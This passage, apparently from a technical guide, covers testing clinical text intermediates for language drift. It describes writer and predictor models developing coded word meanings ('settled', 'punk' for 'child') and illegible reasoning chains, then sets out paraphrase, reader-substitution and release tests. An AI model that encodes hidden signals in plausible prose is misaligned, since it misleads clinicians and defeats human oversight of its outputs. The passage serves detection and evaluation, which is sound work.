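Suppose a writer describes some patients as "settled at discharge" and others as "comfortable at discharge", with no difference in meaning. By chance, slightly more of the "settled" patients in an early training batch return to hospital. The predictor learns to assign a slightly higher risk to any text containing "settled". The writer then gets a higher reward for using that word when the record points to readmission, so training makes it do so more often. That strengthens the association in the next batch, and the predictor relies on it more. Eventually the predictor treats "settled" as a sign of likely readmission, while a clinician still reads it as "calm".

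The same could happen to sentence order, or to the choice between a dash and a full stop. This can happen only if the writer and predictor adapt to each other, as they do in RASPER and ReToP.

In this example, the word also conveys the writer's forecast, so it is a case of encoding. Drift can also happen without a hidden forecast, when a word comes to stand for a different fact.

### What happened to English between French and German

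Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, studied drift in translation, where it is easy to measure. One model translated French image captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had already learned to translate from transcripts of talks. Lee and colleagues then trained them together on the captions, rewarding the first model according to how well the second did:

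R = log p(correct German sentence | English message)

The second model supplied this probability, and it kept training on whatever English it received. The English therefore had the same role as a text intermediate, and the reward had the same form as the log loss for a predicted risk. The reward did not require the English to be correct.

The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

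| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with rewards for fluency and for matching the image | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Without a constraint, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. Anyone who monitored only the final task would have seen steady progress. Training only the second model raised the German score to 22.37 and left the English unchanged, so about three quarters of the improvement was possible without drift.

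Some of the damage was obvious. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the English message was "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The German translation still mentioned a man, though the English message did not. The second model may have learned to read another word as "man", or it may have guessed, since many captions describe men.

In a less obvious change, one model began to use "punk" for "child". It did so in 15 of the 35 development captions whose human translation contained "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words. The German output correctly used "kind", the word for a child, but someone reading only the English would have formed a clear but wrong idea of the picture.

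The reward for fluency came from a separate language model that scored how plausible each message was as English. With this reward alone, much of the grammar was repaired, but Lee and colleagues still found some swaps like the one with "punk". They found none when they added the image reward, which also made the English match the human translations better, though it was slightly less fluent.

The constraints also improved the German output, so accuracy didn't require drift here, though part of that gain may have come from the extra text and images used for the constraints. The models were very small by current standards, and a modern language model starts out much better at English, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what to expect from clinical writers. But the drift occurred because the reward didn't depend on what the words meant, and RASPER and ReToP use rewards of that kind.

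### Readability after reinforcement learning

Training a writer on prediction feedback doesn't always make its prose worse. In *RLPF*, a language model judged summaries written after training more readable than those written before it in 62% to 84% of cases, depending on the dataset. Summaries from the trained writer won 35% to 56% of comparisons against those from a writer rewarded for quality ratings. Some also repeated stock phrases such as "I am always up for a good recommendation". Allowing longer summaries generally improved predictions but lowered the quality ratings.

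Results are more worrying for reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) evaluated 14 models and found that several, including DeepSeek's R1, often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was more readable. Accuracy dropped heavily when a model received only the legible parts of its reasoning, which suggests that it was using the illegible parts. But over many attempts at the same questions, illegibility had no real correlation with performance.

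These findings call for caution. When another researcher repeated the R1 experiment through a different hosting company, almost none of the text was illegible and more answers were right. A faulty installation had probably caused much of the original gibberish. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes trouble reproducing the effect in open models and limits to using a language model to judge legibility.

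Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether reasoning text that is useful for training a model is also easy for people to understand. They trained four language models on questions about which events overlapped in time, using several kinds of reasoning text. Training on R1's reasoning gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models. They then had 100 people rate four kinds of text, with 25 people rating each kind. For the statement "I understood the reasoning followed by the model", R1's reasoning scored 3.46 out of 5, compared with 4.55 for summaries of it and 4.56 for short explanations that a program assembled from the relevant facts. The program's explanations were among the least useful for training.

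R1's text was also much longer than the summaries, which could explain much of the difference. The four models learned by imitating R1's text, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on prose. The study does show that the text most useful to a model can be the hardest for people to follow.

In a hospital, gibberish is less dangerous than a readable phrase that has lost its ordinary meaning, because a clinician would notice gibberish and stop reading. "Settled at discharge" would pass any readability check even if it no longer meant that the patient was settled.

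### What the training safeguards protect

Developers can make drift less likely in several ways, and an assessor should know which of them a system uses before testing it.

The most common is a KL penalty, which makes it costly for the writer to move away from a reference model. For each word, the cost is:

weight × (log probability under the writer − log probability under the reference)

In RASPER, the reference is the writer after supervised training, and the penalty has a weight of 0.02. Suppose this reference would use "settled" and "comfortable" equally often, but the writer later learns to always use "settled" for patients it predicts will return. The penalty for that is 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014. If the writer instead used a word like "punk", which the reference might produce once in a million times, the penalty would be about 0.28. The penalty therefore discourages bizarre words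 much more than it discourages a code made of ordinary synonyms. For scale, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues rescale the rewards in each batch to have a standard deviation of 1.

RASPER's reference model is still a better safeguard than the fluency reward in the translation study. That reward came from a model that wasn't given the French, so a fluent sentence about the wrong thing could score well. RASPER's reference model is given the same discharge note as the writer, so it would usually assign a low probability to a word that doesn't fit the patient.

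Freezing the predictor breaks the cycle that changed the use of "settled", because words keep the effect they had on the predictor before the writer's training began. *RLPF* and *Language Bottleneck Models* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) both use this safeguard. However, a word's effect on an untouched language model may already differ from its meaning to a clinician, and a writer trained for long enough can find phrases that exploit the difference.

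An assessor should also check what "frozen" covers. The main weights of RASPER's predictor are frozen, but its adapters (small added weights) and the layer that produces the risk continue to train, so they can learn a new use for a word.

Choosing a predictor from another model family removes quirks that the two models would otherwise share. RASPER's writer and predictor are both versions of Gemma-2-2B, so it lacks this protection. But using a different family is not enough if the predictor is still training. Lee and colleagues' two translation models started with separate weights and different tasks, yet one still learned to produce the right German from the other's "punk".

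A second model family is more useful as a check after training. *RLPF* trained its summarizer with feedback from Gemini 1.0 Pro, then tested the summaries with PaLM-2 S. PaLM-2 S picked the user's next film with 67.4% accuracy using these summaries and 57.8% using summaries from the untrained summarizer. For books, the figures were 73.4% and 68.9%. A private code that only Gemini could interpret would not have helped PaLM-2 S, so most of the improvement probably came from language that both models could use. Both models come from Google, though, and may share associations that people lack.

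Short texts leave less room for a code, but a few choices of synonyms or optional facts can still convey a risk. RASPER limits each generated summary to 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, during reward training, which leaves room for many such choices. Lee and colleagues also kept each English message no longer than its French source, and the English still drifted. A length limit can even encourage a code, because a word that carries both its ordinary meaning and a coded one saves space.

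Templates are stronger, provided that each field accepts only numbers or words from a fixed list.

The image reward has no standard clinical equivalent, but developers could build one. A separate model would read the text and try to pick out the patient's record from several similar ones, and the writer would earn a reward when that model chose correctly. This would favour text whose words still describe the patient to a reader outside the system. The separate model must not train on the writer's output, or it could also learn any new meanings the writer gives to words.

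One simple check, which needs no predictor, is to list the phrases the writer used for a common finding, such as kidney injury, before and after training. Any new phrase that appears in a large share of the later texts is worth examining. This check would have caught "punk" immediately. It would have caught "settled" only if the assessor had also compared how often the word appeared for patients with high and low predicted risks.

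### The paraphrase test

A more direct test is to reword every text without changing its findings and see whether the system still predicts as well. If the predictor depends on what the text states, rewording should make little difference.

The assessor has another language model rewrite the texts of a set of test patients. This model should come from a different family, and it should receive only the text, without the record, the outcome or the predicted risk. Its instructions are to keep every number, negation, date and expression of doubt, and to change the vocabulary, sentence structure, order and formatting. For the invented patient, it might produce:

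> The patient was prescribed furosemide at discharge. The patient lives alone. The patient has heart failure with an ejection fraction of 30%. Creatinine rose from 1.1 to 1.9 mg/dL.

The assessor then checks that the rewriting preserved the meaning by splitting both versions into atomic claims and confirming that each version supports every claim in the other. Checking only that the rewrite supports the original's claims would miss additions, such as "kidney function worsened", which interprets the creatinine result instead of restating it. Two clinicians should review a sample without knowing how the predictions changed.

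The assessor then runs the installed predictor on the paraphrases. Some loss of accuracy is likely even without drift, because the paraphrases differ in style from the text the predictor was trained on. The assessor therefore needs a control system with the same kind of predictor, trained on the same patients but using ordinary summaries from a writer that never received prediction feedback. These summaries are paraphrased in the same way.

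Suppose these are the AUROCs:

| System | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained writer | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary summaries | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The control loses 0.01, so the paraphrases are good enough for a predictor that reads ordinary prose. The reward-trained system loses 0.12, which is more than 40% of its advantage over chance (0.5). Before paraphrasing, it was only 0.01 better than the control, so a hospital that used it would gain almost no accuracy and would depend heavily on the exact wording.

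Both columns use the same patients, so the assessor can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling them and recalculating the two falls. Generating several paraphrases of each text also helps. If the AUROC is 0.66 with one set and 0.74 with another, the result depends partly on how a particular paraphraser writes.

The averages don't show which words matter, so the next step is to change one phrase at a time. In the earlier test, replacing "Lives alone" with "Lives with his daughter" lowered the invented patient's risk from 0.62 to 0.43, which suggested that the predictor used his living situation. Now suppose that replacing "Lives alone" with "Has nobody else at home" lowers the risk to 0.44. The new phrase means the same as the original, but it lowers the risk almost as much as the phrase that means the opposite. The predictor is responding to the words "Lives alone" rather than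 to the fact they state, so a clinician who took the 0.62 to reflect the patient's isolation would be mistaken.

K and colleagues' finding about "Room air" and "Room air (RA)" was a small example of sensitivity to wording in a system where no learned model wrote the text. Such sensitivity can therefore arise in the predictor alone, which is another reason to compare against a control before attributing it to joint training.

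### Retraining on the paraphrases

A fall to 0.66 could mean that the information was in the wording and the paraphraser removed it. It could also mean that the stated findings still contain the information, but the installed predictor can use it only when it is expressed in the writer's style. To find out which, the assessor also paraphrases the training texts, trains a new predictor on them, and tests it on the paraphrased test texts.

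If the new predictor reaches 0.78, the meaning of the text carries the signal, and the old predictor depended on the style. The hospital can then fix the problem by keeping the paraphraser between the writer and the new predictor, and showing clinicians the paraphrase, since that is the new predictor's input. The installed predictor would still be faulty, because it would treat "Lives alone" and "Has nobody else at home" as different facts.

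If the new predictor stays at 0.66, the useful signal probably lay in the wording. In that case, the findings a clinician can read support an AUROC of only 0.66, and the remaining 0.12 came from something she can't see. A result in between, such as 0.72, would suggest that each cause accounts for about half of the loss.

Both interpretations of the retraining result need checks. A predictor can also fail to recover because it had too little training data or because the paraphrases lost details that the claim check missed. If retraining the control on paraphrased ordinary summaries brings its score back from 0.76 to 0.77, the procedure works, and a failure in the other system is more informative.

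Recovery can also mislead if the paraphraser preserves the code by replacing words consistently. If it always turns "settled" into "calm" and "comfortable" into "at ease", the new predictor could learn the code again. Using several paraphrasers, sampling their wording at random and shuffling the sentences makes this less likely. Recovery may also occur because some prose is easier for a model to learn from. *Shape of Thought* reports that rewriting human-written solutions in a style closer to a model's own improved the results of training on them. The assessor should therefore compare the retrained predictor with the retrained control as well as with its own earlier score.

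Paraphrasing also keeps the writer's choice of facts, so a new predictor could still learn the code in the sodium example. Recovery to 0.78 rules out much of the signal in the wording, but the assessor still needs the earlier tests to check for signals in the choice of facts.

### Giving the text to another reader

The reader-substitution test builds on the earlier suggestion that a clinician use the text to estimate the risk the system predicts. The reader can also be a language model that has never been trained on the writer's texts. If the words have kept their ordinary meaning, such a reader should be able to roughly identify the patients the system rates as high-risk. *Simulatability* is the extent to which a reader can predict a model's output from an explanation.

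The reader should be asked "What risk did the system give?" rather than "Will this patient return?" A clinician who thinks the system gives too much weight to kidney disease can still predict its output correctly.

Clinicians' probabilities may also be consistently higher or lower than the system's, which would reflect a difference in calibration, not drift in meaning. The assessor can avoid this problem with an easier task: showing the reader two texts and asking which patient the system gave the higher risk. Guessing would be right half the time. Readers should do this before they see any of the system's outputs, because with enough feedback a person could learn that "punk" means "child" and pass the test even though the word had not kept its ordinary meaning.

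Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, ran a large version of this test with models as readers. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They gave two much smaller models the opening of each piece, at lengths ranging from the first few steps to the whole, and had them try to finish the problem. The score was the small models' average accuracy over all these lengths. They used only problems that the large models had answered correctly, so a correct answer from a small model also matched the large model's.

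The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of the questions correctly, but its reasoning ranked tenth of 12 for helping the small models. OpenReasoning-32B was only 58% accurate but ranked second. Two of the four most accurate models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, ranked first and third, so the abstract overstates the results when it describes a general pattern of the highest-performing models ranking lowest. The overall correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was −0.35, which could easily be due to chance with 12 models. It is safer to conclude that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful its text will be to another reader.

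The small models could also see the question and work on it themselves. A reader of a clinical text intermediate cannot see the record, so a correct forecast has to come from the text and general medical knowledge.

### Why a correct forecast can mislead

Roytburg and colleagues point out that reasoning consisting only of "the answer is 5" would be short and free of repetition, but most people wouldn't call it reasoning. It would also let any reader forecast the answer perfectly. Similarly, if a clinical text ends with "high risk of readmission", the reader forecasts a high risk because the text states one. That forecast is no evidence that the words in the other sentences keep their ordinary meaning.

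The assessor should therefore remove the stated verdicts, run the predictor on the shortened texts and ask for forecasts of the new risks. Reader and predictor then have the same text. Suppose clinicians compare 200 pairs and choose correctly at these rates:

| | Ordinary summaries | Reward-trained summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts included | 85% | 88% |
| Verdicts removed | 82% | 61% |

The reward-trained system seems slightly easier to understand when the verdicts are included, but clinicians do only a little better than guessing without them. The margin of error for 61% is about 7 percentage points, so the gap between the two systems is much too large to be due to chance. Hase and colleagues' leakage-adjusted score wouldn't help here because every useful text leaks.

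Some verdicts are harder to spot, such as "needs close watching" or a gloomy closing sentence. Roytburg and colleagues' method of revealing the text gradually can help find them. The assessor shows the reader one sentence at a time and records the forecast after each. If the forecasts barely change during the clinical findings and then jump at the last sentence, that sentence is probably a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues also checked whether where the correct answer first appeared could explain their scores, and found only weak correlations of −0.12 to −0.27.

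The assessor can also compare human and model readers. If an untrained language model forecasts the risks well and clinicians don't, the text may depend on associations that language models share and clinicians lack, or the clinicians may have missed a real medical pattern. The assessor can show the clinicians the texts on which the two kinds of reader disagreed most and ask how they interpret the wording. If neither kind of reader can forecast the risks but the system predicts outcomes well, it becomes more likely that the writer and the predictor share a code, and the paraphrase test can help to confirm this.

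A forecast can also be correct for the wrong reason. Sick patients tend to have several alarming findings, so a clinician might forecast a high risk because of the heart failure while the predictor responds only to "Lives alone". *Reasoning Models Know What’s Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* found that a model's internal activity contained more information than the text about which reasoning steps mattered. A reader who has only the text may therefore forecast the answer correctly without knowing which sentences produced it.

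Asking readers to forecast the effect of an edit reduces this problem. They see the original text and its predicted risk of 0.62, then estimate the risk for a version with one change. Most clinicians would expect the risk to fall substantially if creatinine were changed from 1.9 to 1.1, and to stay the same if "Lives alone" became "Has nobody else at home". This predictor would give 0.61 for the first edit and 0.44 for the second, so they would be wrong both times, even if they had forecast the original 0.62 exactly.

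## Deciding whether clinicians may be shown the text as an explanation

After running these tests, a hospital still has to decide what heading, if any, to put above the text on a clinician's screen. The results may conflict. For example, the invented patient's text might match the record and be the predictor's only input, but much of its effect on the prediction might come from particular words. The heading "what the model read" would then be accurate, but "facts that drove the risk" would be wrong.

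Developers sometimes make the stronger claim on weaker evidence. *Holistic Artificial Intelligence in Medicine; improved performance and explainability* (2025) describes a system, xHAIM, that writes explanations of its predictions and presents them as identifying the key factors behind each one. A language model judged whether the explanations cited the patient's documents accurately, whether they made unsupported medical claims, and how clear and useful they were. People checked 50 explanations for each task, and the judge then evaluated 1,000. These checks test grounding and plausibility, so an explanation could get full marks even if changing every finding it cites would leave the prediction the same.

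### A release procedure

Before testing, the assessor records the exact versions of the writer, the predictor and the surrounding software, including the prompt and any length limit. The hospital then writes down the heading it wants to use, which patients and edits it will test, and what result counts as a pass. If it chose the pass marks after seeing the results, it could almost always find some that the system met. Kamalov worked from a protocol written in advance and recorded every deviation from it, and a hospital can do the same.

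Developers have to supply the code and access to the models. They shouldn't choose the test patients or see the edits in advance.

The tests run in this order:

| Test | Who runs it | Pass mark | Where the pass mark comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | An assessor outside the development team | Swapping the record while keeping the text never changes the risk | The definition of a text-only route |
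| Truth | Two clinicians, and a third to settle disagreements | The 95% upper bound on false or unsupported claims is below 3% | Proposal |
| Use of facts | The assessor, after a clinician has written down the expected directions | The risk moves as expected in at least 80% of patients, and changing a fact typically moves it by at least 0.05 more than rewording the fact does | Proposal; Kamalov also fixed a minimum change beforehand |
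| Wording | The assessor, using a paraphrasing model from another family | Paraphrasing lowers the AUROC by at most 0.02 more than it lowers the control's | Proposal |
| Hidden judgement | The assessor and a statistician | STRIPE-X is no lower than the score for predicting without the text, and changing an attribute that the text doesn't name moves the average risk by less than 0.05 | Puli and colleagues for STRIPE-X; proposal for 0.05 |
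| Clinicians' decisions | Clinicians who didn't help to develop the system | With the text, clinicians override wrong predictions at most 10 percentage points less often than without it | Proposal |

The checks that take less time mostly come first. Tracing the routes from the code takes a few days, and if the text doesn't reach the predictor, there is no reason to pay clinicians to check how the predictor uses it. The truth test comes next because a hospital shouldn't show false statements about a patient under any heading. The test of clinicians' decisions comes last because it needs the final heading and takes the most clinical time.

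The proposed pass marks are starting points, and a hospital should be able to explain why it chose its own. Under the 3% limit, an assessor who checks 300 claims, each from a different patient, can accept at most three faulty ones. If each text made four claims, a true error rate of 3% would still mean that about one text in nine contained an error. A hospital that finds this too many could set the limit at 1%, but even no faulty claims among 300 would only just meet that limit.

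The 80% threshold for direction is much stricter than a test against chance. A result of 60 patients out of 100 would pass a test against chance, even though the displayed reason would point the wrong way or make no difference for the other 40. The 0.05 threshold suits an outcome as common as readmission. If only 2% of patients had the outcome, hardly any edit would change the risk by that much, so the hospital should set a relative threshold instead, such as a fifth of the original risk.

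### Separate results for patient groups and a second hospital

A system can pass on average and still fail for the patients who most need a correct explanation. Suppose the assessor edits the creatinine result in 1,000 texts, and the predicted risk changes as expected for 89% of the 850 medical patients but only 30% of the 150 surgical patients. The overall figure is 80%, which is a pass, but a surgeon who relied on the heading would be misled more often than not.

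The hospital should name the groups beforehand, for instance by age, sex, language, main diagnosis and length of record. It also has to expect some false alarms. If ten groups each have a 5% chance of failing by bad luck, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 40%. The hospital can retest a group that narrowly fails on new patients, if the protocol allows this for every group. If the group fails again, the software can use the weaker heading for patients in that group and keep the stronger one for everyone else.

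The truth test is especially hard to pass for small groups. Even if the clinicians find no errors, they need about 100 claims from different patients to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 3%. The hospital may never have that many for a rare disease, and it should use the weaker heading unless it does.

Testing the system at a second hospital is stricter than testing it on other patients from the first. Doctors there write notes differently, order different tests and use different abbreviations, so the writer's inputs change even when the patients' illnesses don't. The assessor should run the system there unchanged, which many studies don't do. Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues, for example, trained ReToP's predictor afresh on the eICU records. Retraining is a reasonable way to measure accuracy, but it creates a new predictor that may use the same sentences differently, so edits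 that worked on the original predictor would be weak evidence of how the new one behaves.

### Matching the heading to the evidence

The three claims introduced with the text-only design now become three possible headings. Each one needs more tests than the one above it:

| What the interface says | Tests it needs | Label to use if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| "What the model read" | Routes | "Part of what the model read" if the predictor has other inputs; "Computer-written summary, not used for this risk" if it doesn't receive the text |
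| "Facts that drove the risk" | Routes, truth, use of facts, wording and hidden judgement | "What the model read" |
| "How the record led to the risk" | The same tests, edits to the record for every important fact, and a writer whose choices someone can trace | "Facts that drove the risk" |

The hospital should show clinicians only text that passes both the truth test and the test of how it affects their decisions. If a fallback heading claims more than the tests support, the hospital has to use one that claims less.

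In Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues' RASPER, the predictor receives coded data as well as the summary, so the summary could be labelled only "Part of what the model read". A summary shown with a ReToP readmission risk computed at α = 0 would need the label "Computer-written summary, not used for this risk". Text written by a learned model can't be labelled "How the record led to the risk", because nobody can trace how the model chose what to write.

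A design without a learned writer has a better chance of producing text that clinicians may be shown as an explanation. Demirel and colleagues argue that experts can audit their global rubrics more easily than summaries written separately for each patient, including for bias against subgroups. When a script fills in the fields, an expert can trace each line back to the record. But the language model that turns the completed fields into numbers is opaque, so the hospital would still have to test which fields change the predicted risk and whether small formatting changes do too.

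### One tool, taken through the table

Suppose the hospital wants to display the invented patient's four statements beside the 0.62 under the heading "Facts that drove the risk". Its assessor gets these results:

| Test | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Record swapped, text kept | The risk stays the same for all 200 patients | Yes |
| 300 claims, one from each of 300 patients | 3 are unsupported, or 1%, with an upper bound of 2.6% | Yes |
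| Stated laboratory results and diagnoses changed | The risk moves as expected in 57 of 100 patients, typically by 0.01 | No |
| "Lives alone" changed, then reworded | Changing the fact lowers this patient's risk by 0.19; rewording it lowers the risk by 0.18 | No |
| All texts paraphrased | AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.66; the control's falls from 0.77 to 0.76 | No |

The hospital can show that the predictor received only the text, and that the statements in the text are nearly always true. About 1% of statements are unsupported, so about one text in 25 contains one. But the clinical facts barely affect the predicted risk, and the one statement with a large effect has it because of its wording. According to the table, the hospital may therefore show the text under the heading "What the model read", but not under a stronger one. It does not need to run the tests for a hidden judgement, because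 no result could justify the heading the hospital wanted.

The heading should come with a warning, such as "Correcting a statement may not change the risk as you would expect". Without one, a clinician would naturally assume that a statement in the model's input, such as "Creatinine rose from 1.1 to 1.9", had affected the predicted risk. Even with the warning, it is safer to show the predicted risk of 0.62 alone and put the text on a separate screen for clinicians who want to check the input for mistakes.

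Even if the hospital displayed only statements it had checked against the predictor, the tool could still mislead clinicians. A similar checking loop by Kamalov raised the accuracy of claims about missing tests to 69% for models with publicly available weights and 99.9% for a commercial one. Here, the software could edit the text automatically and report, "If the patient lived with his daughter, the estimate would be 0.43." That would be true of this predictor, but merely rewording "Lives alone" would lower the estimate almost as much, so the clinician would wrongly attribute the drop to the change in living arrangement.

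The control system, whose writer never received prediction feedback, is a better option. It might pass the other tests and qualify for the stronger heading, and its AUROC is only 0.01 lower. If the hospital cares about the explanation at all, it should probably accept that small loss and run the procedure on the control system.

### What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

A heading is useful only if clinicians act on it sensibly. Much of the earlier research concerned images. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see a model's predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians read short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive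 pulmonary disease was the cause. Each saw two cases without predictions, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model.

| What clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

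The explanations were heatmaps, coloured overlays on the chest x-ray that marked the areas the model had relied on. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians mostly followed the model despite this visible sign that something was wrong.

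Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. The trial shows that even an explanation that exposes a model's mistake may not be enough. A heatmap is harder to interpret than a sentence, so a sentence such as "The model relied on the patient's age" might have worked better, but that would need testing.

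Later imaging research had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The second increase wasn't statistically significant.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence on text. It tests CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected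 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on the citations. The table covers only cases in which either CORA or the physician, but not both, was right at first:

| | Physician saw no supporting citation | Physician saw at least one |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
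| CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Trusting the citations was sensible, because CORA's answer was right 93% of the time when most raters thought at least one citation supported it, compared with 66% otherwise. But that trust also led physicians to give up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong answer seemed to have support.

These comparisons weren't randomised, so wrong answers that seem well supported may have come up more often on difficult questions, where the physician was already less sure. 23 cases is also a small number. The study had no group that simply reconsidered the question, so part of the overall gain could have come from thinking again.

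The result is a reason to worry about the text intermediates that look best. The invented tool's statements are true 99% of the time, so a clinician who spot-checks them against the record will find them accurate. That would probably make her more willing to accept the 0.62, even when it is wrong. Checking the text against the record is necessary, but it also makes an irrelevant text more persuasive.

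*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received AI advice with or without an explanation in ordinary language. The rate of appropriate reliance on the advice was 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points higher with explanations, depending on how the advice was presented. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier clinical studies, in which almost every type of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to advice without necessarily making them better at spotting errors.

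Experience seems to help people resist wrong advice, though not reliably. In dermatology experiments described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, explanations made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which probably encouraged trust. According to the review, none of the studies it found had directly tested whether fluent text from language models makes the problem worse.

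Evidence from routine care also suggests that doctors don't simply copy what a language model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found that researchers could do little better than guess which clinical notes came from physicians who had the chatbot's help. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans didn't differ detectably either. The trial suggests that laboratory-style experiments may exaggerate the danger. But the chatbot didn't display a predicted risk, and comparing whole groups of notes could miss a few decisions that changed for the worse.

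These studies suggest that a hospital's own test should include wrong predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, so the result doesn't show what happens when the model is wrong. Clinicians should see some predictions with the text and some without, in random order. If they override 40% of wrong predictions without the text, the hospital would need about 300 judgements of wrong predictions in each condition to rule out a fall of 10 percentage points in that rate with the text, and nearly 1,200 to rule out a fall of 5. It would need more than this because these figures don't account for the similarity between judgements by the same clinician.

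The hospital can also test whether clinicians respond to the content of the text or only to its presence, using past cases so that nobody's treatment is affected. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the factors in an explanation and their contributions, and showed clinicians the faulty versions without telling them. If a hospital did this with the invented tool and clinicians became just as confident in the 0.62 as they did with the original text, the text would be building trust regardless of its content.

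### Whether accuracy can be enough

If explanations do so little to help clinicians catch errors, a hospital might reasonably drop them and rely on evidence that the predictions are accurate. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made the best-known case for this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argued that current explanation methods can't reliably justify a decision about an individual patient, and that thorough validation, including at other hospitals, is a more direct way to make a system safe. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism they only partly understand, because trials have shown that the drugs work.

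The trial by Jabbour and colleagues supports much of this argument. Testing by age group could have exposed a model that predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80, whereas clinicians who saw the heatmaps mostly failed to act on them. The invented tool is also consistent with the argument. Researchers can measure its AUROC without the four statements, and a clinician who saw only its numerical output would at least not be misled about the patient's kidneys.

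Relying on accuracy alone is hardest to justify when the validation data contain the same fault as the model. Jenna Wiens, a senior author of the trial, gives an example quoted by Malcom and Smith. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model may learn that being female lowers the risk. Validation on similar records could then make the model look accurate, because the recorded diagnoses would agree with it. Someone has to find out that the model is using sex, which its average error won't show.

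Accuracy is also measured across many patients, while a clinician often knows something about one of them that the model wasn't given. If the creatinine of 1.9 was a laboratory error, she needs to know whether the model received that result and whether correcting it would change the prediction. She can't learn either from an AUROC, even a perfectly validated one.

Asking who needs the explanation partly reconciles these arguments. An assessor with time and access to the model can change the patient's sex in 500 records and measure the effect, which is a much better way to find a hidden bias than relying on a busy clinician to notice it in a heatmap. The clinician mainly needs to see the inputs, correct any that are wrong and get a new estimate. So a hospital can use a well-validated risk estimate without an explanation, as long as it has checked for such biases and doesn't claim to give a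 reason for the estimate. The argument for validation does not justify showing clinicians an untested explanation alongside the estimate, even if the estimate is accurate.

### What regulators and reporting standards require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. Roughly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a professional's decision, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA's current interpretation of these criteria is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a set of non-binding recommendations that the agency published on 6 January and reissued on 29 January.

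FDA recommends that, to meet the criterion on independent review, developers describe the software's purpose, its inputs and, in plain language, how they developed and validated the algorithm. The output should also give relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data. FDA adds that a recommendation is easier to understand if clinicians can "clearly understand how the logic was applied for the patient". It considers urgent decisions unsuitable for such review, because clinicians wouldn't have time for it and are more likely to defer to the software.

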